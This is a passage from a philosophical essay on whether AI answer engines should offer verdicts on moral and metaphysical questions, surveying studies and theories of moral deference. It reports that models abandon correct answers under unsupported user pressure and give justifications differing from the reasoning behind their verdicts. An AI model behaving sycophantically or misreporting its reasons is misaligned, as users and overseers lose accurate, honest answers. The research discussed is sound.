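Sherman shows that conciliationism, which sounds modest, can have immodest results if we treat everyone as a peer. In a 2014 Gallup poll, Americans were almost evenly divided on abortion and assisted suicide, so a conciliationist would suspend judgment on both. Large majorities thought human cloning was wrong, so Sherman, who tentatively sees nothing inherently wrong with it, would have to become highly confident of the opposite. An answer engine that followed this method would be agnostic about abortion and dogmatic about cloning purely because of how many people held each view. Its answers would also depend on whom it counted. Sherman guesses that a significant majority of the world's population opposes gay marriage, and counting people from past centuries would bring in their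 views on slavery.

It is unclear whether an engine is anyone's peer. A language model has processed more arguments about abortion than any person could read, but nobody knows how biased it is. Because it learned from the writings of the people who disagree, its agreement with one side is not independent confirmation.

High confidence on a contested question seems to require a specific reason to think the other side has gone wrong, such as a factual error or a conflict of interest. This does not rule out all opinions. Well-informed philosophers dispute conciliationism itself, so by its own standard they should not be too sure of it.

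### Advice that people rate highly

Some researchers have tried to measure moral competence by asking people what they think of a model's answers. This work began with Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Its developers had trained a language model on about 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments, and it responded to any situation with a short verdict such as "it's wrong". Visitors soon found that adding a few words could reverse its verdicts, and they got it to approve of genocide that made everybody happy. Critics also objected that Delphi presented an average of people's opinions as what is right, when such an average shows at best what those people think.

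Later models did much better with the public. In Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred GPT-4's evaluations to those written by university students, which was not a very demanding comparison.

In a study published in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues tested GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, against a stronger opponent, Appiah. They had 900 people rate the model's advice and his on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist. The raters found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reported that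 nuance was the only measure with no significant difference.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that it was wrongheaded to treat the average judgment of casual online raters as more reliable than Appiah's. A rater who reads quickly may reject an answer that took careful thought. A rating of "correct" also shows only that the rater agrees with the answer. If most raters shared a moral mistake, advice that repeated it would score higher.

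Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, dealt with some of these problems. They used 20 dilemmas that the Times had published after GPT-4's release, so that the model would not have seen them in training. They point out that GPT-4o might have seen some of the dilemmas in Dillion's study. They also gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, so that style would matter less. The raters included MBA students, members of the public and a panel of 17 academics and clergy. Their ratings of GPT-4's advice and Appiah's did not differ significantly on a seven-point scale of usefulness. When raters had to choose, they picked the model's advice 57 percent of the time.

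So GPT-4o had a clear lead over Appiah, but GPT-4 only roughly tied with him. Style may partly explain the difference, though the models, dilemmas and raters also differed. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025) makes a similar criticism of Aharoni's study. It is still impressive that a 2023 model could write moral advice that clergy and ethicists found as useful as a leading philosopher's, but advice can help someone think even when its conclusion is wrong.

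### How well models reason

Another approach is to grade the reasoning. MoReBench, a test from 2025, pairs moral dilemmas with criteria that professional philosophers wrote, such as whether the response identifies everyone the decision affects. Leading models met about 60 to 75 percent of the criteria, which seemed to show that they reason rather badly about morality.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the MoReBench test was unfair. The philosophers had listed what a good answer should consider, while the models had to write an answer, which need not mention every consideration. So Zhu and Lazar gave the models the philosophers' task. On 100 dilemmas, the lists by three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 percent of the philosophers' criteria. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 percent of the philosophers' criteria broke MoReBench's rule that a criterion should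 not be tied to one line of argument. After they had other models rewrite those criteria, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3 percent.

This is good evidence that models know which considerations bear on a dilemma, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model by current standards, covered 81.2 percent of the philosophers' points, so the task may not separate good moral judgment from wide reading. Language models also did much of the rewriting and grading. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a model could do well here and still fail in messier situations where it has to notice for itself what matters. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues had already made that complaint about earlier tests, which mostly used ready-made scenarios with the moral features highlighted.

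### Tests that need no answer key

Researchers can also look for failures that count against an engine whatever the right answer is. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put nine models in charge of simulated tasks in three scenarios. In one, the model detects a leak at a chemical plant and must either intervene at once or obey an instruction to wait for legal review. Both choices are defensible. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario that differed only in wording, and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of severity. Rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points, and no model was coherent across all three scenarios. The models were acting as agents and had to choose, so an engine that writes a few paragraphs on euthanasia may be more consistent. But a system whose decision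 depends on the phrasing can't be tracking the moral features of the case.

Pressure from users is another test. Studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, usually measure how often a model gives up a right answer. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) also measures how often pressure corrects a wrong one. Kim and Flanigan told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without giving any reason, and collected 972,000 responses. An answer to a moral question counts as right if it matches the label in ETHICS, an existing collection of moral test questions. The figures are averages across the models under strong pressure.

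| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before any pressure | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Wrong answers corrected under helpful pressure | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Right answers abandoned under misleading pressure | 31.8% | 37.1% |

On factual questions, the models gave way more readily when the pressure pointed towards the truth, but on moral questions the direction made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason first made them give way more in both directions, and telling them to ignore outside opinion made them give way less in both. However, every question had two options, so a score of 50.3 percent is about what guessing would produce. Models that could not tell right answers from wrong ones beforehand could hardly be expected to resist only the misleading pressure. The models were also old by the standards of 2026, with GPT-4o among the strongest. The study shows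 those models gave way to unsupported moral pressure, but it is weak evidence of how today's best models behave.

A third group of studies compares what models choose with the reasons they give. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) used 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. Whether models reasoned before or after deciding affected both their choices and their reasons. Models that reasoned first saved the larger group about 79 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for models that decided first. Yet the explanations given after deciding appealed more to consequences, such as how much the survivors would contribute to society.

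In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas and sorted them by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. They placed 86 percent of the responses in the two highest stages, compared with about 20 percent for human adults. Choices and reasons were strongly associated overall, but some mid-sized models gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers assigned to lower stages. This mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasoning and not to their choices, since someone can defend either choice at any stage. For example, a man who steals a drug to save his wife may be acting on principle or out of fear of what her family will think.

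Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, gave nine models 200 ambiguous dilemmas. Without ranking types of argument, they identified the type each model used and asked the critical questions it invites. An appeal to consequences, for instance, invites the question of how likely those consequences are. The models' answers scored well above the minimum standard on every measure. But every model whose reasoning could be examined gave a justification that used a different type of argument from the reasoning before its verdict in at least 20 percent of the dilemmas. This need not be dishonest, since a person can have several good reasons for one conclusion, but a user who finds fault with the stated reason may not have addressed whatever produced the verdict.

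Together, these studies are stronger evidence than the missing check alone that engines' verdicts are untrustworthy. But they apply only to the models and tasks they cover, and better training could remove the faults. A perfectly consistent engine would pass all of these tests and might still be wrong. Changes in an engine's views are also hard to assess. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, but no test can show whether that was progress.

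### "Are you conscious?"

An answer engine might seem to be the best available source on one metaphysical question, which is whether it is conscious. A system is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that system. If an engine is conscious, people may be able to wrong it. Consciousness may also affect its moral competence, since some philosophers think that moral judgment requires first-hand acquaintance with feelings such as joy and suffering.

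Looking inside the system does not settle whether it is conscious, because there is no agreed theory of consciousness. Some theories say consciousness depends on how a system processes information, for example on whether it makes information available to many of its parts at once. On these theories, suitable software could be conscious. Other theories tie consciousness to living bodies or to physical features of brains that ordinary computer chips lack.

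When a person says that she is in pain, we have reason to believe her, partly because we know pain from our own case and she is built much as we are. A language model, by contrast, learns from an enormous amount of text by people describing their experiences, so it could describe experiences fluently whether or not it had any. Its makers then shape its replies in post-training, which they can do without knowing whether it is conscious. The model learns to deny being conscious if the people who rank its answers prefer "As an AI, I have no feelings", or to express uncertainty if they prefer an open-minded reply.

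We can state the problem exactly with Bayes' theorem. A reply is evidence of consciousness only if it is more likely from a conscious system than from one that is not. The odds that the system is conscious, after hearing the reply, are:

odds before the reply × (probability of the reply if conscious ÷ probability of the reply if not conscious)

Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a model is conscious, a probability of 10 percent, and post-training makes the model deny consciousness 99 percent of the time whether or not it is conscious. The fraction is 0.99 ÷ 0.99, or 1, so the denial leaves the odds at 1 to 9. A "yes" from a model trained to say "yes" 99 percent of the time in either case would be just as uninformative.

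Before models were heavily post-trained, the user's wording had much the same effect. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, published a conversation with LaMDA, the company's conversational model, in which its replies included the claim that it was aware of its own existence. Lemoine had asked whether it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient. The writer Janelle Shane then asked GPT-3 what it was like to be a squirrel, and it produced a description just as readily.

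Denials that language models have emotions or self-consciousness deserve the same scepticism as claims that they do. Scientific American's article on moral advice states in its subtitle that they lack both, but gives no argument for this. It may well be true, but an engine trained to repeat it would be answering a contested question about itself without giving reasons.

Better evidence may be possible. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed keeping an AI system away from all talk of consciousness and seeing whether it came up with the idea by itself. This test doesn't work on ordinary language models because their training text is full of such talk. Other researchers have suggested training models to report accurately on internal states that outsiders can verify, and then asking them about consciousness. If a model's reports about itself became accurate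 in general, its answer would deserve some weight. But nobody could independently verify that this accuracy extended to experience.

An engine can still answer truthfully when asked whether it is conscious. It can outline the main theories, explain what each implies for a system like itself, and add that its own testimony is weak evidence because its makers trained it how to answer. People can check these claims without knowing whether the engine is conscious.

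### Competence without a verdict

An engine can be good at setting out arguments even if nobody can tell whether its verdicts are right. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) distinguish moral assistants that make judgments for people from those that help people make their own. They argue that an assistant can help someone through a hard decision without being sure of the right answer. It also doesn't need to be a moral agent, because the validity of an argument does not depend on its source. This at least partly answers the worry that a system without feelings cannot give moral advice.

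People can check much of this work. If a user asks whether euthanasia is wrong, a doctor can check the engine's claims about palliative care, a logician can check whether its conclusions follow from their premises, and people on either side can point out arguments it omitted. A Catholic and an atheist can agree that a summary of the cosmological argument leaves out a premise, even though they may never agree about God. Zhu and Lazar's results suggest that current models are already good at finding the relevant considerations, which is the part that most needs wide reading.

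The task still requires moral judgment, because someone has to decide which considerations are relevant and which views are too bad to include. One proposal would avoid this by letting users supply their own principles and having the engine work out what follows from them. Galatolo and colleagues object that this could turn the engine into an echo chamber, and that some principles, such as maximising the suffering of others, are inadmissible. Excluding them means taking a moral position. Galatolo and colleagues also tested how well openly available models construct explicit moral arguments. They found persistent weaknesses, particularly in abductive reasoning (inferring the most plausible explanation or interpretation when strict deduction is not possible).

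So the argument from incompetence does not justify refusing to discuss contested questions. It counts most heavily against verdicts without reasons, which give users nothing to check. Verdicts with reasons are harder to rule out, because users can examine the reasons even if they can't measure the engine's record. But the studies of stated reasons suggest that these may not be the reasons that produced the verdict.

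## Is it wrong to take moral answers on trust?

Suppose everyone knew that an answer engine reliably gave correct moral answers. Would it be all right to believe them simply because the engine gave them? Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, asked this about an imaginary app called Google Morals. Someone asks the app whether the pleasure of a steak justifies the animal's suffering, gets the right answer and believes it. Howell thinks there is something wrong with this, even though there is nothing wrong with relying on Google Maps to get around a city you don't know. Many philosophers agree, but they have had trouble explaining what is wrong with it.

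They call what she does moral deference, which means believing a moral claim because someone else says so, without grasping the reasons for it. Howell focuses on why a person keeps believing the claim. If the app's answer makes her notice a good reason not to eat steak, and she goes on believing the answer for that reason, she has taken advice without deferring. Answer engines can give reasons as easily as verdicts, so using one need not involve deference.

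Hardly anyone thinks moral deference is always wrong. Children have to defer, and a sociopath often should. Howell claims only that, other things being equal, it is better to reach a moral belief without deferring. He thinks the fault lies in the person who defers, not in the act.

Howell also thinks some kinds of deference are worse than others. A man who gives up eating octopus because a biologist tells him octopuses feel pain is trusting her about a fact, which seems fine. A man torn between honesty and honouring his parents might ask a priest who shares his values which matters more in this case. Howell finds that somewhat troubling, even though the priest only works out what the man's own values imply. He is most troubled by someone who had no view on whether suffering matters until a priest gave him one.

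### Why Google Morals seems worse than Google Maps

The difficulty of checking moral advisers is a good reason to distrust real ones, but it can't explain the unease about an app that everyone knows to be reliable. Howell adds a case in which a man with amnesia can rely only on his former self. If he finds out that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should believe it again. But if he has forgotten his moral views and finds out that he used to think abortion wrong, it would be odd for him to start thinking so again on that basis, though he has no special reason to distrust his former self. Deference also seems worse, if anything, where people agree. Someone who had to look up whether it is wrong to torture people for fun would worry us more than someone who looked up whether euthanasia is wrong.

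Howell is also dissatisfied with the idea that deference takes away people's autonomy, since a user can freely choose to consult the app and freely decide whether to act on the answer. He doesn't accept that people who defer must act for the wrong reasons, either. In one example, Sally and Bobby both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, while Sally tells it because lying is wrong. Howell finds Sally's attitude more natural.

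Howell has more sympathy for the idea that working out what is right is every person's job. We would think little of a surgeon who brought a textbook to the operation, even if he followed it perfectly. Howell imagines Gary the Googler, who wants to do the right thing but looks everything up because he doesn't trust his own moral intuitions. If accused of neglecting his job, Gary can answer that he never applied for it, doubts that he is any good at it and would like to resign. If a surgeon resigned for those reasons, we would have no further complaint. We would still object to Gary handing over his moral decisions, so the comparison doesn't explain why nobody can leave this job to an expert, as they can with surgery.

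The most popular explanation is that deference gives people moral knowledge without moral understanding. Its leading defender, the philosopher Alison Hills, argues in *Moral Testimony* (2013) that understanding why something is wrong consists of several abilities: following an explanation, giving one in your own words, reasoning from the explanation to the conclusion and back, and doing the same in similar cases. Suppose an engine tells someone that buying factory-farmed pork is wrong. If she understands why, she can explain that it pays for severe suffering in return for a small pleasure. She can also see that the same reason counts against eggs from caged hens but not against eating a deer that died in an accident. If she has only the answer, she will have to ask the engine about the eggs too.

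Understanding is useful because it lets people judge new cases correctly. Hills also thinks that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of self-interest acts rightly but earns no moral credit. Hills says much the same of a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. She would therefore be less impressed with Sally than Howell is. She also compares understanding to swimming or riding a bicycle, which people learn mostly by practice and hardly ever by being told how.

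Howell agrees that people who defer usually lack understanding, but he doubts that this is all they lack, and he invents some characters to show why. Urkel has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he asks Google Morals whether unnecessary pain is bad and works out everything else from its answers. He can explain his conclusions as well as anyone, yet something is badly wrong with him. Alastair has thought hard about ethics and has strong intuitions, but a subtle error has led him to a false conclusion. He lacks understanding, since no one can understand why a false claim is true, but he doesn't have the failing of someone who defers. Ursula can't explain her moral views and leaves theory to others, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it, and most of us would rather have her as a neighbour than Urkel.

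The philosopher Paulina Sliwa also thinks Hills puts too much weight on explanation. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account can't explain why first-hand experience matters so much to it. *The New Puzzle of Moral Deference* (2020) objects instead that respectable ways of forming moral beliefs also fail Hills's test. Someone can show that a moral claim is true by deriving an absurdity from its denial, without knowing why it is true. If that method is acceptable, a lack of understanding can't be what makes deference objectionable.

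### Howell's account from virtue

Howell's own explanation draws on Aristotle's idea of virtue, though he thinks people can accept it whatever their moral theory. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A virtue is a lasting disposition to act, feel and judge in certain ways, and these have to fit together. A generous person gives, is glad to give and can tell when giving is appropriate.
2. People's moral beliefs normally come partly from such dispositions. Someone who thinks cruelty is wrong usually also recoils from it.
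3. A belief that someone holds only on trust comes from outside her character, and the feelings and motives that usually go with it may never arrive.
4. The belief also stands apart from her other moral beliefs. If she knows that early abortion is permissible but not why, she can't tell what follows about killing a newborn.
5. Deference can therefore reveal that someone lacks a virtue, bypass the virtues she has and make it harder for her to develop better ones.

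This explains the contrast with Google Maps, because there is no particular way a person ought to feel about the quickest route to Brooklyn. Opera is an intermediate case. It is a little odd, but harmless, for a man to believe on a critic's word that Verdi's *Aida* is a great work while being unmoved by it. But we would be right to worry about him if he believed on someone's word that suffering is bad and felt nothing about it.

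Hills replies that taking a moral claim on trust could be the first step towards virtue, with the feelings and the connections to other beliefs coming later. She adds that people who see for themselves that helping the needy is right may not care much about it either. These are good points, and Howell accepts some of this, since he grants that children become virtuous partly by deferring. His account seems more convincing as a description of what can go wrong when someone defers for years than as a complaint about someone who looks up one answer.

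Sarah McGrath gave the problem much of its present form. She separates pure moral deference from cases like the octopus-eater's, in which a person trusts someone else only about the facts. She also examined the idea that pure deference is odd because anyone who thinks hard enough can find moral truths for themselves. Fritz reports her reply in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*. The amount of moral disagreement suggests that people can't actually find these truths just by thinking hard. If the claim is only that they could in principle, the same is true of very long sums, and no one objects to trusting someone else's arithmetic. McGrath tentatively favours an explanation based on understanding. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* credits her and Hills with the view that deference is incompatible with morally worthy action.

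*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests a more deflationary explanation, that moral deference looks suspicious because it looks like deference to someone no better placed to judge than we are. On this view, the unease should disappear once we know that the adviser is better placed. Howell's unease persists even though he assumes that Google Morals is reliable. But nobody has ever met a moral adviser they knew to be reliable, and our reactions to an imaginary one may owe a lot to our experience of advisers we didn't know to be reliable.

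### Wedding costs and a cousin from the country

Defenders of deference start from more ordinary cases. In one, from Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012), Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask his parents, who are richer than hers, to pay more. They ask a friend whose judgment they trust. Few people would object to this. Unlike their friend, the couple have a financial interest in one answer. Other people may also be better at some kinds of moral judgment because they have had more practice. Sliwa compares this to reading X-rays, and suggests that someone with many siblings may be better at noticing unfairness than an only child. She denies that it is always better to think further after getting advice, because a biased person who reopens the question may be misled by the bias again.

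Sliwa thinks the disturbing examples in the literature are disturbing for reasons other than taking a moral answer on trust. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is alarming because he doesn't already know, but given that he doesn't, calling the friend is the best thing he can do. A woman who asks her mother to make her moral decisions so that she can blame her mother afterwards has a bad motive. Hills accepts that such factors explain part of the unease but says it is still disputed whether they explain all of it.

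Sliwa's third explanation matters most for answer engines. Eleanor, who has begun to have doubts about eating meat, asks a generally reliable friend, who tells her it is wrong, and she believes it. Sliwa agrees that this is a mistake, because well-informed people disagree about meat and another equally sensible friend might have told Eleanor the opposite. Sliwa would say the same about trusting one expert on a painting that some experts attribute to Monet and others call a fake. So one of the best-known defences of moral deference does not extend to contested questions. It would cover trusting an engine's advice to Tom and Sara about the wedding, but a user who believed an engine's verdict on abortion would be in Eleanor's position.

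Sreenivasan (2015) thinks in *A Plea for Moral Deference* that even defenders of moral deference concede too much when they look for an excuse for it. In his example, a poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview and needs somewhere to stay. The host has a tiny flat and a baby. He could offer the floor, ask a friend with a bigger place or pay for a hotel, and he doesn't know whether generosity requires him to pay. His friend Gina, who he knows is a good judge of generosity, says it doesn't. He believes her but can't see why she is right.

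Critics say that the host, by deferring to Gina, has missed out on understanding. Sreenivasan replies that the host could only defer, guess or do nothing, and none of these would have helped him understand, so the value of understanding gives him no reason to choose one over another. If he could have worked out the answer, his fault is that he didn't try, and he would be just as much at fault if he had guessed. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), similarly argues that even if relying on testimony is often less than ideal, it doesn't follow that people would understand more by ignoring reliable testimony.

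This is persuasive about Gina, who may judge generosity well without being able to explain her judgments. But a language model can produce an explanation in seconds, so someone who settles for a bare verdict from an answer engine has often passed up a chance to understand. On Sreenivasan's reasoning, the fault would lie in not asking why, and an engine could prevent it by giving reasons unprompted.

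### When someone else pays for the mistake

David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that deferring is sometimes a duty. In his example, as described in Covaci's *Against Moral Deference* (2019), Enoch has to decide whether to vote to fund a war. He has an opinion, but he knows that his friend Alon is usually right about such things and that he tends to end up agreeing with Alon. If he votes on his own judgment and gets it wrong, other people will suffer. Enoch concludes that he ought to defer to Alon, because everyone has a duty, other things being equal, to minimise the risk of wronging others.

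Some invented numbers show how strong this argument is. Suppose you face 100 decisions with two options each, and every wrong choice harms one other person. You choose correctly 70 percent of the time and your adviser 90 percent of the time. If your mistakes are independent of each other's, the results look like this:

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You right | 63 | 7 |
| You wrong | 27 | 3 |

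You would harm 30 people by deciding on your own and 10 by always deferring to the adviser. The two of you disagree in 34 cases, and the adviser is right in 27 of those, or 79 percent. So even when you have listened to the adviser and still think you are right, the adviser is more likely to be right. The difference of 20 people follows from the two success rates alone, whether or not the mistakes are independent.

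To justify relying on your own judgment, you would have to say that what you gain from each decision is worth tripling the risk of harming a stranger, from 10 to 30 percent. Enoch doesn't think moral understanding could be worth that. It would be strange to risk other people's interests to improve yourself morally, since caring about those interests is a large part of being moral.

The case for deferring is weaker if practice makes you better. Suppose you would be right 70 percent of the time for 20 decisions and 95 percent of the time after that. In those first 20 decisions you would harm six people where the adviser would have harmed two. You would then do slightly better than the adviser, but would need another 80 decisions to make up for the four extra people harmed. That might be worthwhile for a judge or a doctor, who makes such decisions all the time, but most people vote on a war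 only once or twice in their lives.

People can also practise moral judgment without putting anyone at risk. Howell distinguishes deferring in action from deferring in belief. A man who can't judge clothes may wear the shirt his wife recommends without believing that it looks best. Covaci notes that Enoch is mainly concerned with action. Enoch could therefore think the war through and keep his own conclusion, but vote as Alon advises to protect the people affected.

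The 90 percent figure is the weakest point in the case for deferring to answer engines, because nobody knows how often an engine is right about contested questions, or whether it is right more often than the user. Enoch had some evidence that Alon was reliable, because he had repeatedly disagreed with him and later decided that Alon was right. A user could keep a similar record of an engine, but it would be weaker evidence if the engine was simply good at persuading people. People can also often act cautiously without consulting an adviser or settling the question. Someone who thinks that eating meat might seriously wrong animals can reduce that risk by eating lentils instead.

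Covaci accepts that a single act of deference may be harmless but objects to making a habit of it. People learn to deliberate about what to do by deliberating, and each time they defer they miss some practice. This is a reason not to defer regularly, though other reasons can outweigh it, and she applies it to personal decisions as well as moral ones. Similarly, people who always follow Google Maps may never learn the streets. Most of us accept that because we can manage without knowing the streets, but it would be harder to manage without being able to decide what to do. An engine that is free and always available also makes the habit of deferring much easier to form than a wise friend does.

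### Trusting others about God and free will

Philosophers have long been uneasy about taking metaphysical claims on trust. In *Should We Believe Philosophical Claims on Testimony*, Allen quotes John Locke, who compared borrowed opinions to fairy money, which is gold in the giver's hand but turns to leaves when the receiver tries to use it. A century later, Thomas Reid thought no philosophical opinion should rest on authority, however many people accepted it.

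This suggests that the trouble with moral deference is not simply that moral claims are normative. Deferring to others about whether God exists seems awkward to many people, even though that question is not about what anyone ought to do. And *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* points out that deferring about etiquette, which is normative, seems appropriate.

Controversy is surely part of the explanation. Someone who asks one philosopher whether free will is compatible with determinism could easily have got the opposite answer from another, just as Eleanor could have from her friends. Even experts have reason to be modest, since *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) says that an individual philosopher is rather unlikely to hold the right view. *The testimony challenge against the possibility of philosophical knowledge* goes further and argues that testimony can't justify philosophical beliefs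 at all. If so, anyone with only testimony to go on, as most people have on most philosophical questions, would have to be a sceptic.

That seems too strong, because philosophers do agree on some things. Since Edmund Gettier published his counterexamples in 1963, nearly all have accepted that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. A student who believes this on her lecturer's word has good grounds. But unless she knows the counterexamples, she can't do much with the belief, which was Locke's complaint. A lack of understanding is therefore a drawback in metaphysics too, even where philosophers agree.

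Howell's account from virtue applies less well to metaphysical questions. It is no defect in someone's character to believe on an engine's word that a statue and its clay are two things, and to feel nothing about it. Belief in God is different, because for many believers it involves love, gratitude and trust, and someone who accepted God's existence only as a fact would be missing most of what they care about. But religious traditions disagree about whether to accept beliefs on authority. Catholics accept some doctrines on the authority of the Church. Sreenivasan traces the opposite idea, that everyone can find the moral truth without an expert, to the Protestant Reformation and its denial that any human being controls access to salvation. An engine that told users never to accept religious claims on authority would be taking a side in that dispute.

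Enoch's argument seldom applies to metaphysics. Nobody else gets hurt if a user is wrong about the statue, and she can suspend judgment for as long as she likes. The main exceptions are questions that bear on how to treat others, such as when a fetus becomes a person or whether a machine can suffer. A mistake about these could harm someone else, so it might matter a great deal whether an adviser is more likely than the user to be right. But it is very hard to tell who the better adviser is on these questions.

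### Does it follow that engines should not answer?

Even if users should never believe a moral claim just because an engine makes it, that is a rule about how users should form beliefs. To conclude that engines should not make moral claims, we would also have to assume that users can't, or mostly won't, read a verdict without deferring to it. Without that assumption, the same argument would rule out sermons, newspaper columns and frank moral advice from friends.

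A user can take a verdict into account without adopting it. Fritz distinguishes three ways of responding to someone who disagrees. Suppose a user is 90 percent sure that eating meat is permissible, and an engine answers that it is usually wrong. She might become less confident, say 75 percent sure, suspend judgment, or switch to the engine's answer because the engine gave it. Only the last is deference. Fritz argues that the most plausible objections to deference, including Hills's and Howell's, don't count against the other two responses. A user who treats the engine as one source among several, alongside her sister and a book by a philosopher, can therefore learn from its verdict without doing what these philosophers object to.

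Users can more easily avoid deferring to an engine when it gives reasons. Hills uses the term "pure moral testimony" for a moral claim made without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals". If an engine adds that farming causes severe suffering, the user can check whether that is true, ask whether it applies to the farm she buys from and try the principle on other cases. She won't gain understanding just by reading the explanation, but she can use it to practise moral reasoning. The reasons an engine states may not be the ones that produced its verdict, but that matters less here. If the reason is good and the user grasps it, she understands why the conclusion is true, however the engine reached it.

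Still, reasons don't guarantee that a user is thinking for herself. Fritz imagines someone to whom every moral claim his pastor makes immediately seems obvious. The man could sincerely say that he believes each claim because it strikes him as right, but this is no better than ordinary deference. A fluent engine might have the same effect on some users. Fritz also describes a person who already thinks factory farming is wrong, but is so dazzled by a professional ethicist who agrees that he loses track of his own reasons and comes to believe it only because she does. An engine that confirms what users already think could similarly leave them with a worse basis for believing it.

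There is evidence that people adopt models' moral views, and a company that knows this can't put all the responsibility on its users. The objections to deference apply most to a bare verdict on a basic moral question, because accepting one on trust is the foundational kind of deference that Howell finds most troubling. They hardly apply to factual information. A conditional answer falls in between, because the user still has to decide whether to accept the premises.

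### Engines that ask questions

Another remedy is for the engine to question the user instead of answering. The philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed such a system in 2020 and named it after Socrates, who claimed to have no wisdom to teach and examined other people's opinions instead. They objected to systems that make moral decisions for people or calculate what to do from a user's values, because both leave the user with little to do but obey. Their Socratic assistant would supply relevant facts, ask users to clarify their terms, point out faults in their reasoning and remind them of their biases, but leave the decision to them.

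If a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, such an assistant might ask her whether it is wrong to hurt a dog for fun, what makes it wrong, and whether the same is true of a pig. Working through these questions exercises most of the abilities on Hills's list. It also answers Covaci's worry fairly directly, since the user practises deliberation every time she uses the system.

But questions can steer people as much as answers do. The question about the dog leads towards vegetarianism, and asking whether it is wrong for a lion to eat a gazelle would lead away from it. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates often gets people to agree to one small step after another until they reach a conclusion he plainly had in mind. A user may be less wary of this than of a direct answer, because she thinks she reached the conclusion herself.

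Questioning also works badly for the people who most need help. Hills retells an example from the philosopher Karen Jones about Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. In less obvious cases, he often can't see the evidence that the women he knows are pointing to. Asking him more questions would probably produce more mistaken answers, and Jones thinks he should take the women's word for it. A user who starts from bad premises might leave a Socratic conversation with more consistent bad opinions. If she is biased, every question gives her another chance to rationalise, as Sliwa would point out. The method may improve her arguments, but it is less clear that it would give her the feelings that Howell thinks virtue requires, which Ursula had without any arguments.

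An assistant that never answers would also be frustrating. Someone who has to decide by tomorrow whether to let doctors switch off her father's ventilator may want to know what a well-informed adviser would do, and if the assistant kept asking what she means by dignity, it would in effect be refusing to answer. For less urgent matters, an engine could ask users what they think and why, then give its own answer with reasons. Users would get some practice at moral reasoning and could still learn that they had missed something. But the engine couldn't make them take the question seriously, and people in a hurry would presumably type whatever got them to the answer fastest.

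## Would a few engines change what people believe?

Eleanor's friend persuaded one person that eating meat is wrong, but an answer engine that says the same to everyone who asks could persuade much of the public. A handful of companies now answer the same questions for more than a billion people. According to the argument from influence, a lean that would be harmless in one adviser could therefore shift public opinion and narrow the range of views people hold. The argument doesn't assume that the engine is wrong or that users are at fault for believing it.

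Suppose advice moves 3 percent of the people who receive it to the adviser's side. A newspaper that reaches 2 percent of the public would shift 0.06 percent of the public, and a rival newspaper would probably push the other way. An engine that reaches half the public would shift 1.5 percent, which could decide a close referendum on assisted dying. These numbers are invented, and the real effect seems to depend heavily on the model's instructions.

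### Why shared errors don't cancel out

Suppose a million people can't decide on a moral question, so each of them adopts an adviser's answer. Assume that the question has a right answer and that every adviser has a 30 percent chance of getting it wrong. In one society, 1,000 advisers reach their views independently and have 1,000 followers each. In the other, everyone asks the same engine.

| | 1,000 independent advisers | One shared engine |
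|---|---|---|
| People misled on average | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Likely outcomes | Between 271,000 and 329,000 misled | Nobody misled, or all million |
| Chance that most people are wrong | Practically zero | 30 percent |

In the first society, the share of advisers who are wrong has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. The likely range is two standard deviations either side of the average, and the share falls within it about 95 percent of the time.

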